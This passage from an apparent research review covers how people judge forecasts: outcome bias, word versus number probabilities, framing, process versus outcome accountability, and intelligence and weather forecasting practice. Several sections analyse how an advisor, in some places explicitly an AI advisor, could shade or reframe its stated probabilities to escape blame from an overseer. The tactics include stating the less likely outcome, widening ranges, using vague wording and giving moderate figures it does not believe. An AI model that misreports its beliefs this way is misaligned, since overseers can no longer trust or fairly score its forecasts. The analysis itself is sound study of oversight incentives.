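Collins and Mandel explain this by directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. "Unlikely to rise" draws attention to the stock not rising and sounds like advice to stay away. "A 20% chance of rising" mentions the rise and leaves the advice unclear. A forecaster who says "unlikely" therefore gets more credit when the stock falls and more blame when it rises than one who says "20%". "Likely" and "70%" both draw attention to a rise, so the choice between them doesn't affect credit or blame.

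When asked to translate "unlikely" into a number, people gave 48% on average, which rules out the simpler explanation that they heard it as a bolder forecast than 25%. They were judging the forecast as if it were advice. Its numerical error correlated with credibility, but that correlation vanished once Collins and Mandel controlled for whether the advisor had seemed to give a clear recommendation that turned out well.

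Whether words protect an advisor therefore depends on which forecasts the overseer looks at. If the advisor's 20% is right, the event fails to happen four times as often as it happens. Weighted that way, the results favour words in both experiments. If the overseer looks only at forecasts that went wrong, they favour numbers. (This assumes that credibility adds up from case to case, and each participant judged only one forecast.)

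Words also differ in direction, with some drawing attention to the chance that an event will happen and others to the chance that it won't. Jenkins and Harris, in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, had 436 people read experts' forecasts of how far a flood would reach. When a probable flood did not arrive, experts who had said there was a "good chance" lost more credibility than those who had said it was "not entirely definite". Part of this difference may be fair, since people in a pilot study took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%, so "good chance" was the worse forecast. When an improbable flood did arrive, people thought "doubtful" was less correct than "small chance", but experts who had said "doubtful" lost no more credibility.

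### The same probability from two sides

A 70% chance that a team will win is the same forecast as a 30% chance that it will lose, and any scoring rule treats the two alike. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, ran seven experiments on whether people also treat them alike. In one, a student predicts the result of a football game between universities A and B, and B wins. When the student had given A a 70% chance of winning, 52% of participants said the prediction was wrong, compared with only 21% when the student had given B a 30% chance. A replication in Beijing found a similar gap in accuracy ratings.

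In another experiment, people saw both possible results of a vote on student bus passes. The table gives their first ratings of the forecast's accuracy, from 1 to 7, and the average rating an advisor could expect if the 70% probability was correct.

| Forecast | Rating if it passed | Rating if it failed | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70% chance of passing" | 5.97 | 2.64 | 5.0 |
| "30% chance of failing" | 3.79 | 3.74 | 3.8 |

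The forecast of a 30% chance of failing got almost the same rating whatever happened. Collins and Mandel found something similar in their first experiment, where the outcome made much less difference to how people judged an advisor who had given a low number. So an advisor can protect itself from blame without changing any probability, by always giving the probability of the less likely outcome. It gets less praise when things go as expected, but it loses nothing if nobody reviews its successes. An advisor reviewed only when suppliers fail therefore protects itself best by always saying "a 10% chance of failing" rather than "a 90% chance of surviving".

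This preference can reverse the ranking of two advisors. Yeung described two analysts to 85 participants. One had given a company an 80% chance of going public, and the other had given it a 15% chance of staying private. The company stayed private. The first analyst had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.64 against 0.72, but 66% of participants thought the second had made the better predictions.

### Naming the winner

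People also give more credit for getting the winner right than for being close. Naborn and Bogard (2024), in *The Pick-the-Winner-Picker Heuristic*, asked 164 people to compare two pundits. One had predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The pundit who picked Jones was closer, off by 4 points instead of 6, but people preferred the one who picked Smith (d = 0.58). In a later study, people still preferred the pundit who had named the winner even when the weather on election day had probably decided the result.

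Although it isn't foolish to like the pundit who picked the winner if only the winner matters, picking the winner can be a poor basis for choosing a forecaster. In Naborn and Bogard's simulation with professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters chosen for having picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those chosen for their small errors.

These pundits predicted margins, not probabilities. If people judge probabilities the same way, an overseer will care much more about whether the advisor's forecast was on the right side of 50% than about how far it was from 50%. An advisor that lowered its forecast from 85% to 60% would then lose little credit if the event happened. Neither Yeung nor Collins and Mandel tested this, because they didn't compare a bold forecast with a cautious one on the same side of 50%.

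Vague ranges have a clearer advantage. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) report four experiments on forecasts that gave a range of possible sizes for floods and volcanic eruptions. People treated every outcome inside a wide range as equally well predicted and paid little attention to how far it was from the forecaster's most likely value. An advisor judged this way can avoid a miss by widening the range.

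People sometimes reward boldness instead. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) summarises 16 studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago. People's satisfaction with a prediction dropped sharply between exactly right and slightly wrong, and much less as the error grew further. The Brier penalty, by contrast, rises faster as the error grows. Going from 10 to 20 percentage points off adds 0.03 to the penalty, and going from 80 to 90 adds 0.17. An advisor judged by people like Dietvorst's participants has a reason to give the single most likely figure, even if doing so risks a large error.

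A high stated probability can also make an advisor look more expert, an effect called the confidence heuristic. But Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain. A moderate probability may therefore impress a reflective overseer whether or not the advisor believes it.

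### Blame for AI advice

There is little direct evidence on whether a stated probability or a disclaimer changes how people blame an AI advisor, its maker or the person who followed it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined the broader question of how people divide responsibility between humans and AI.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. Participants divided responsibility between the person and the advisor on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher numbers put more on the advisor. The average rating was 37.8 for human advisors and 35.7 for AI advisors. Participants therefore held people slightly more responsible when the advice came from an AI, but punished them no differently.

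In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 people rated an AI as more of a cause of a bad outcome than the human involved (73 to 60), but blamed the two about equally (65 and 62). The ratings differed greatly between the experiment's three conditions, so these averages don't support a general rule about who gets the blame.

Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often faulted the user for not understanding what the AI could and couldn't do, and some faulted the programmer. If people reason this way, a disclaimer could shift blame to the user, who had been warned. This is a guess, because the finding is about what users should have known, not what the AI had told them.

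Two experiments come closer to studying uncertain advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played games with two AI advisors that displayed their confidence. After each game, the players said whether either advisor had been completely wrong with high confidence. Their answers show whether people notice such errors, but not whether lower confidence would have reduced the blame. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), the AI was right every time it intervened, so there was no AI error to blame anyone for.

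A direct test would keep the advice and the bad outcome the same, and randomly vary whether the AI had said "1%", "10%" or "unlikely" and whether it had added a disclaimer. Without such a test, the experiments on human advisors are the best available guide, but it is unknown how well their results apply to AI.

### Making case review fairer

Because most case reviews follow a failure, outcome bias and hindsight bias both lead reviewers to judge the advisor too harshly. Training people to avoid hindsight bias, or warning them about it, has not worked well. In the analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias found just as much of it as studies that didn't.

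Changing what reviewers see has worked better, but only partly. Yeung showed 115 people the same election forecast from both sides, as a 20% chance for one party and an 80% chance for the other. The wording shifted their ratings by 1.22 points on a 7-point scale before they saw the second version, and by 0.70 points afterwards. About three quarters agreed that the two versions were logically the same, but 58% didn't change their rating. In another of the experiments, people who were better with numbers were less likely to prefer the analyst with the worse score.

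Putting numbers next to verbal probabilities makes it clearer what the advisor meant. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. Readers' interpretations overlapped with the official range by 66% on average when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", compared with 32% without it. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up helped much less.

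Reviewers can also pay less attention to who won if the question makes the winner less important. In an experiment with 443 people, Naborn and Bogard found that participants had a weaker preference for the fan who named the leading team when the predictions were about the half-time score rather than the final score. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before people gave their ratings reduced outcome bias.

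The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer so that it can't bias the review. This works only if the overseer also sends the reviewer forecasts that turned out well, because a reviewer who receives only failures can guess what happened.

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still misjudge the process. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 41 people about a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, who had agreed with her physician to start treatment only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients, so even a positive result would raise the chance to only 17%, too low to justify treatment. The test also had costs and risks. On the scale from −30 to 30, participants gave a physician who ordered it anyway an average of 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. They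 gave a physician who rightly skipped it −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. Reviewers like these would favor an advisor who ran a useless check over one who rightly skipped it, even if only the first case ended badly.

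## Experiments on people who are held accountable for forecasts

The last section described biases in the people who judge forecasts. Forecasters who know they will be judged may also change their behaviour, by searching harder, playing safe, or spending their time on whatever the overseer measures. Psychologists have studied this by comparing people told they will answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability) with people told they will answer for their reasoning (process accountability). Process accountability led to better results in most short laboratory experiments, but outcome accountability did so in a ten-month experiment with real forecasts.

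### The laboratory case for process accountability

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and found that it sometimes improves judgment, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes judgment worse. In experiments that compared the two directly, holding people accountable for how they reasoned (process accountability) usually worked better than holding them accountable for results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports, among other results, that people who had to explain their reasoning paid closer attention, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects.

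Psychologists offered two main explanations. One is that people who answer for results may be blamed for events they can't control, and the stress may narrow their thinking. The other is that demanding accuracy doesn't help people achieve it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who ran two of the best-known experiments in 1996, compared such a demand to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

Their own results were more modest than the general conclusion. According to the summary in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability did not make judgments more accurate overall. It improved calibration in the first experiment and informativeness in the second, but it also led people to use irrelevant information more often.

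The timing of accountability also matters. In Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), people read strangers' answers to a personality test and then predicted how the strangers would behave. Those who knew before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and more appropriately confident than those who did not have to justify theirs. People who learned of the requirement only after reading the answers showed no such benefit. An overseer who asks for reasons only after a supplier has failed is therefore unlikely to have improved the forecast.

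The benefit also depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), 131 students predicted the popularity of mobile phones that differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. The students made 120 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Half expected an interview about their strategy, and the other half expected a grade for accuracy.

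In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed number of points to a phone's popularity. In the complex version, phones that would have scored in the middle under the simple rule were the most popular and those at both extremes the least, so no feature was good or bad in itself. Students who expected the interview did better only in the simple version. A second experiment with 87 students showed the same pattern. On a popularity scale from 0 to 10, the typical error in the simple version was 2.46 under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. The gain came from students who did poorly on a test of abstract reasoning, because those who did well on it needed no prompting.

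de Langhe's thesis *Contingencies* (2011), which includes these experiments, also describes an older one that shows how a reward for accuracy can backfire. In 1986 Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to guess from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. They supplied a simple rule (guess "honours" if at least two of the grades are As) and said that it would be right 70% of the time. People who were paid for accuracy abandoned the rule more often than others, presumably hoping to beat 70%, and did worse.

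### How well the laboratory findings hold up

In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis from Rotterdam, Sluga found almost no independent replications of these experiments and ran one using the phone task. Process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half the original size and the statistical evidence was much weaker. Calibration was similar in both groups. Sluga also notes that one team failed to reproduce the finding about failing projects, and that the only study known to have measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

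Most of the older experiments also lacked a control group. They compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so they couldn't show whether the first helped or the second hurt. Hoffmann and colleagues included a group that didn't have to justify anything. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them.

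Explaining their estimates made no difference to people's accuracy. In the additive task, where explaining should have helped most, the average error on new bugs was 6.2 points for people who had explained themselves and 5.8 for those who hadn't, on a scale of 0 to 50. The evidence was about 11 to 1 in favour of no improvement. The quality of an explanation was also only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the estimate (0.16). People became slightly less confident in an estimate just after explaining it, so an overseer who asks for reasons might get more cautious forecasts but not more accurate ones.

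Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability caused the harm in the earlier studies. Their experiment can't settle this, because it paid everyone for accuracy in every round, which is itself a form of outcome accountability. Some newer work still favours process accountability. In van Rinsum's experiment, reported in *How to improve project funding decisions*, 83 students played a clothing company's manager and judged a trial of longer opening hours. Van Rinsum concludes that holding managers accountable for how they decide is likely to improve such decisions.

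Another objection is that "process accountability" meant something different in the laboratory than it does in most organisations. Patil and colleagues point out that participants usually had no idea what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so the safest response was to think broadly and prepare for any question. In most organisations, people know exactly which procedures their managers approve of, and the safest response is to follow them whether or not they work. Patil and colleagues also suspect that the experiments conveyed more respect to process-accountable participants, who often had an interview in which someone wanted to hear their views, than to outcome-accountable ones, who often got only a bonus.

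### A ten-month test with real forecasts

The laboratory tasks were short, and the experimenters knew the right answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested accountability on questions that nobody could yet answer (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). They used the fourth season (August 2014 to June 2015) of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 forecasters were mostly American, male and highly educated, and about two thirds of them worked in teams. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015, and could change their probabilities until a question closed.

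All participants first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them to look for base rates, update their forecasts as news arrived, review past mistakes and study the interests of powerful people. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of accountability.

The experimenters told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible by whatever method worked. These forecasters received a Brier score and their ranking each time one of their questions resolved, about three times a month.

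The experimenters told the process group that they would judge the quality of its forecasting process, as described in the course, and promised that bad luck on a question would not lower anyone's score. These forecasters received a process score every month. They also learned how their questions had turned out, but got a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season.

The hybrid group received both kinds of score, and Chang and colleagues told its members that each would count for half.

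### How the process score worked

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it measured activity. To choose the measures, Chang and colleagues searched the data from the three earlier seasons for habits that went with accuracy. They settled on four:

- the average number of forecasts per question, including updates
- the average number of links in each written explanation
- the number of clicks on news stories within the tournament's website
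- the number of "key comments", the explanations that a forecaster submitted for rating

The four counted equally. The forecaster with the best combined result got 50 points and the one with the worst got none.

The other half came from ratings of the key comments. Trained forecasters from a separate part of the tournament, who weren't competing with the commenters, gave each comment one to five points based on how useful it was for their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the lessons of the course. Each comment had about 11 raters on average, who did not see the commenter's name or stated probability.

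A forecaster could therefore earn up to half of the points through activity alone. Changing a forecast by one percentage point every morning earned the same credit as changing it in response to news, although responding to news is more likely to improve accuracy. The four habits were correlated with accuracy in seasons when nobody earned points for them, but rewarding a habit can break that correlation because people may adopt it just for the points. Chang and colleagues limited this risk by describing the scoring method only in general terms, so the forecasters didn't know exactly which activities counted.

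### What happened to accuracy and to shared knowledge

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2. The table also gives these scores on the 0 to 1 scale, and how often someone who read a forecaster's explanation changed their own forecast because of it.

| Accountability | Brier score of pooled forecasts (0 to 2) | The same on the 0 to 1 scale | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
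|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 0.139 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 0.149 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The outcome group did best, beating the process group by 0.053 on the 0 to 2 scale. That is about as much as a forecaster would lose by misstating every belief by 16 percentage points. The reported test implies a margin of error of roughly 0.03, assuming the questions are independent, but several questions about the same conflict would not be.

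The difference was smaller when forecasters were scored individually. On average, process-accountable forecasters scored 0.018 worse than outcome-accountable ones on the 0 to 2 scale, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The hybrid group's scores did not differ detectably from the outcome group's.

Pooling could have widened the gap if members of the process group agreed more. On the 0 to 1 scale, the Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, so averaging improves a group's score more when its members disagree more. Greater agreement in the process group would fit with its members sticking to the same approved methods. This explanation is only a possibility, because the pooled and individual analyses also weighted the forecasts differently.

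Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The outcome group's lead in pooled forecasts also grew while a typical question was open.

Some of the most striking evidence of growth over the season comes from a second measure, the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome. This measure isn't proper. It is the naive rule from the first section, scored so that lower is better, and it rewards forecasters for exaggerating. On this measure, the outcome group's pooled forecasts pulled steadily further ahead of both other groups'. In Brier scores, their lead over the process group's grew only slightly from early to late questions, and their lead over the hybrid group's didn't grow at all. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have been growing boldness. The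 individual Brier scores are better evidence that outcome-accountable forecasters learned more, because they show the gap growing under a proper rule.

Process accountability did better at spreading knowledge because explanations from the process group persuaded readers more often. Readers changed a forecast after about 106 of every 1,000 readings of an explanation from that group, compared with 82 for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group the writer belonged to, and the average improvement was about the same size.

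These results show that accountability changes where forecasters put their effort. The process group had a reason to write explanations useful to others and wrote more persuasive ones, while the outcome group had a reason to find out what worked and made better forecasts. An overseer who wants both accurate forecasts and explanations that colleagues can use has some reason to choose the hybrid. The hybrid group's pooled forecasts were only 0.01 worse than the outcome group's on the 0 to 1 scale, and its explanations persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's.

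### Why the outcome group may have done better

Chang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that process accountability encourages conformity. Following approved practice protects forecasters from blame, so they have little reason to look beyond it. Forecasters who are accountable for outcomes are freer to experiment, because they can try a method, see how it scores and drop it if it fails. In a changing world, this freedom should matter more as time passes. Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight simulation in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed.

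The same freedom was a disadvantage in the honours experiment, where the experimenters had supplied a good rule and people who tried other approaches did worse than those who followed it. Whether freedom helps depends on how much the approved method can be improved.

Some of the tournament's results fit this account less well. Chang and colleagues had reasoned that standard practices could give the process group an early advantage while the other groups were still learning what worked, but no such advantage appeared. The approved methods also seem to have been good, since forecasters who reported using more of the course's advice were more accurate in all three groups. The process group still did worse, even though it had the strongest incentive to use that advice.

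Feedback offers a simpler explanation. The outcome group saw its Brier scores several times a month, and the process group had to wait for them until the season was over. Process forecasters could compare their forecasts with the results themselves, but nobody did the arithmetic for them. The experiment compared two packages, each with its own instructions and its own feedback, and it can't show which part of the package mattered. (The process group also lost slightly more people during the season. About 80% of its members stayed, against 85% of the outcome group, and the effect of this on the scores is unknown.)

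The study's most important limit is that Chang and colleagues tried only one version of process accountability. They acknowledge this, and that a critic could blame the result on guidelines that were too vague, too burdensome or wrong, or on feedback that came too slowly. More detailed feedback on each piece of advice might have helped. An overseer could also reward something quite different from clicks, links and useful comments, such as whether a forecast started from the correct base rate. The study is therefore strong evidence against this process score but weaker evidence against process accountability in general.

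The setting also made it easier to learn from results, because the forecasters had more than 130 questions with clear answers. Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with fewer chances to learn. An advisor that gives a 1% chance of disaster once a month may get no useful feedback from outcomes for years.

The forecasts also did not affect the events. Tetlock and Mellers wrote the chapter *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011) for US intelligence agencies after a decade of public blame. They warn that a sound forecast can look wrong because someone acted on it. If an advisor gives a supplier a 60% chance of failing and the manufacturer responds by rescuing the supplier with a loan, the advisor gets a worse Brier score than if the manufacturer had ignored the warning and the supplier had failed.

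### The comparison with no accountability

Chang and colleagues also report that accountable forecasters did much better than unaccountable ones. In a separate comparison, pooled forecasts scored 0.282 under outcome accountability and 0.411 without accountability. This gap is more than twice the gap between outcome and process accountability, but it is much harder to interpret.

The unaccountable forecasters were recruits who had responded to press coverage of the tournament. They used a different website, met fewer entry requirements, took no training and received no feedback on their methods or results. Chang and colleagues say that the two groups were not well matched and that they did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group.

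The paper compared trained and untrained forecasters under outcome accountability and found no significant difference between their scores (0.277 and 0.269). Training is therefore an unlikely cause, but the recruitment and the missing feedback remain possible explanations. People who never learn how their forecasts turned out have little chance to improve, whether or not anyone holds them to account. The paper's estimate that outcome accountability helped about twice as much as process accountability depends on this comparison, so an overseer shouldn't rely on it.

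### Accuracy is not honesty

The tournament reveals little about strategic hedging, because its forecasters had almost no reason to hedge. No client acted on their forecasts, and nobody stood to lose a job over a confident mistake. The outcome group's Brier score rewarded honest probabilities. (Its members also saw their rankings, which may have tempted a few of them to gamble, as contests do.)

The raters who scored the process group never saw the stated probabilities, so a forecaster who believed 85% and wrote 60% would have received the same process score as if they had written 85%. These forecasters therefore had no incentive either to shade their forecasts or to avoid shading them. The same would be true of an AI advisor whose overseer grades only its written reasoning.

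Chang and colleagues recorded only the forecasts people submitted, not what they privately believed, so they could not detect dishonesty. Tetlock and Mellers stress that accountability can change how people think, or only what they say they think. A higher Brier score could come from a worse belief or a less honest report.

People adjust to their audience when they have something to gain from it. *Do the Right Thing*, a paper in the journal *Marketing Science*, describes an experiment in which professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

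People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers of intelligence analysts could similarly inflate their accuracy scores by taking on more easy questions or by introducing looser scoring rules that count a miss as "almost right". An overseer can prevent both by fixing the questions and the scoring rule in advance. The tournament fixed its scoring rule in advance but let forecasters choose which questions to answer, so Chang and colleagues had to allow for differences in difficulty when they compared individuals.

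Overseers don't necessarily use such evidence to choose between process and outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which American managers preferred outcome accountability for people they distrusted, apparently because they thought results were harder to fake. When the managers read that teachers had tampered with test scores to meet their targets, the liberals mostly blamed the targets and wanted to judge the teachers' methods instead, while the conservatives blamed the teachers and wanted stricter targets. When they read about company managers who had manipulated figures on minority hiring, the two groups reversed their positions.

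## Forecasting institutions, inquiries and court cases

The volunteers in the forecasting tournament risked little by being wrong. Intelligence analysts and weather forecasters can lose their reputations, and in Italy six scientists and an official faced prison over what they said before an earthquake. The records of such institutions show how people word forecasts when they could suffer for being wrong. But nobody assigned the institutions their rules at random, so it is harder to tell why their forecasts differ.

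### Intelligence estimates without numbers

National Intelligence Estimates are the US intelligence agencies' joint reports on questions such as whether a government will survive or a country will build a nuclear weapon. Friedman and Zeckhauser reviewed 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012). Only 16 (4%) expressed any probability as a number, even counting betting odds and phrases like "close to even". Seventy (18%) discussed several possible outcomes without conveying how likely each was.

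Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016), in *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, give a stronger version of this finding, that 96% of "key judgments" lacked a clear numerical equivalent. The original count covered whole documents. Since a single "1 in 5" anywhere was enough to put a document among the 4%, the share of individual judgments with a number was probably below 4%.

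The missing numbers matter to readers of the estimates. A 2007 estimate called it "unlikely" that Iran would be able to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could mean 10% or 40%, and could rest on solid information or guesswork. The problem is worse for rare disasters. Cold War estimates regularly called a Soviet attack unlikely, which everyone already believed, but didn't indicate whether the yearly risk was nearer 1% or 0.01%.

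Analysts don't share a vocabulary for probabilities either. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts between them listed 170 different phrases they used to express probabilities.

An overseer can't compute a Brier score from such phrases. Abbot Smith, who gave talks about the estimates on intelligence training courses, once tried to count the right and wrong judgments and work out a batting average, but he wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that this "proved to be impossible". A batting average would have been a poor measure anyway, because it works like the naive rule from the first section. An analyst who thinks a dictator has a 60% chance of surviving the year does best by predicting flatly that he will.

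### How much accuracy coarse categories lose

Many analysts defend stating probabilities in words by arguing that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions. If they are right, replacing exact percentages with a few broad categories should not make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the same series of tournaments as the accountability experiment.

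The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into two, three or seven categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much the Brier score worsened on each question. The two-category scale corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The three-category scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-category scale to official scales that run from "remote" to "almost certain".

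| Categories | All forecasters, average loss | All forecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, official US scale of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three | 11.8% | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two | 31.4% | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most accuracy when forecasts were rounded into categories, because they made good use of probabilities near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to three categories turns the 2% into 16.7% and the score into 0.028, about 70 times as bad. Rounding to the official scale loses less accuracy because its end categories are narrow, so the same forecast becomes about 3%.

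The medians of these percentages are a better guide than the averages. The superforecasters' average loss with two categories was 562%, largely because of questions on which they had almost no error to begin with.

Using the official seven-step scale made ordinary forecasters only slightly less accurate. This supports using words, provided that readers take each word to mean the middle of its official range. They often don't, as the earlier experiment with sentences from US intelligence reports showed. Friedman and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by using coarse categories but did not include the effect of readers misunderstanding the words.

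When forecasters other than the superforecasters gave very high or very low probabilities, rounding to seven equal categories slightly improved the typical score, because it made overconfident forecasts less extreme.

The study has other limits. Everyone in it forecast in percentages, so it can't show how the same people would have done if they had thought in words from the start. The questions closed an average of 76 days after the forecasts, much sooner than many intelligence questions do.

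### What numbers do to analysts and decision makers

Critics of numerical probabilities worry that leaders might mistake a number for solid evidence and rush into action, and that analysts might judge worse when they have to think in percentages. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested both worries on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers at about the rank of colonel.

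In the first experiment, officials read about proposed operations such as a hostage rescue in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and others that there was a 65% chance. Using numbers instead of words made no significant difference to support for the operations in the main group of 208 officials. In a second group of 199, who saw only the hostage case, numbers lowered support from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale and raised willingness to wait for more information from 3.14 to 4.11.

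Friedman and colleagues leave the reason open, but arithmetic may explain part of it. The hostages were "likely" to be there, and a rescue was "very likely" to succeed if they were, which sounds promising. In numbers, the probabilities were 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home.

The second worry had more support. The 208 officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half used percentages and half chose from seven phrases. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted the percentages into the same seven steps. The officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse, or 6% to 11% worse under other ways of converting the phrases. Their answers were too extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. Most of the difference in scores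 came from the least accurate quarter of the officials, and the more accurate half showed no significant difference.

Officials in that experiment hedged less when they gave numbers, contrary to one of its hypotheses, which was that they would hedge more because a number is harder to reinterpret afterwards. But they were filling in a research survey, not signing a report that a congressional committee might later examine in public.

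Real reports do look more cautious. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. In Canada, by contrast, the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence official Alan Barnes studied forecasts that analysts had made in their daily work, a project Mandel introduces in *Policy Options*. Their 2014 paper covered 1,514 forecasts, which were well calibrated and highly informative but tended to be underconfident, especially when they mattered more for policy.

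We would expect this pattern if analysts hedge when a mistake could hurt them, but it doesn't prove that they do. The two studies used different people and questions, and managers edit real reports before they go out. Analysts may also have been more careful with important questions simply because they were important.

### Why analysts prefer words

Analysts give reasons for choosing vague words besides avoiding blame. According to Dhami, Barnes observed that Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers because they found a number hard to calculate, worried that it would suggest a precision they didn't have, and feared that it would make their performance easy to score. Dhami adds that people generally find words easier and more natural. Only the fear of being scored concerns blame, and an analyst can sincerely hold all of these views.

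In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) give another reason experts avoid numbers: they doubt their readers can handle them. But several studies have found that people prefer to send probabilities as words and receive them as numbers. Mandel and Irwin also cite a count of US National Weather Service tweets, in which 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words. Weather forecasters publish percentages every day and are scored on them, so fear of scoring can't be why they use words on Twitter.

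Analysts sometimes avoid percentages because they are instructed to. A 2015 memorandum from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which Friedman and colleagues quote, says that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood.

Forty years earlier, the same agency had tried the reverse (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). In January 1976, after the Pentagon complained about phrases like "it is believed", the agency began adding percentages to some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. One of the generals behind the idea argued that if the weatherman could use numbers, so could intelligence analysts. Of the 750 readers the agency surveyed, 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency extended the percentages to all major judgments in one series of reports.

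The practice lapsed within a few years. The officials who had pushed for it left, and interviews with 97 readers and producers of intelligence found little demand for it. Analysts complained that a percentage made a hunch look scientific. One of them, Don Mathis, also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track consistently whether the judgments proved right. The agency had adopted weather forecasters' percentages without their scoring, so its analysts had no way of learning how often the events they rated 70% likely actually happened.

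### Weather forecasters

The National Weather Service has published the chance of rain across the United States since 1965. A rain gauge shows within a day or so whether it rained, and the service routinely scores the probabilities. In a study published in 1977, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler checked four years of rain forecasts from Chicago. Over most of the probability scale, the frequency of rain was within a few percentage points of the forecast. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, list meteorologists among the few professional groups that have proved well calibrated.

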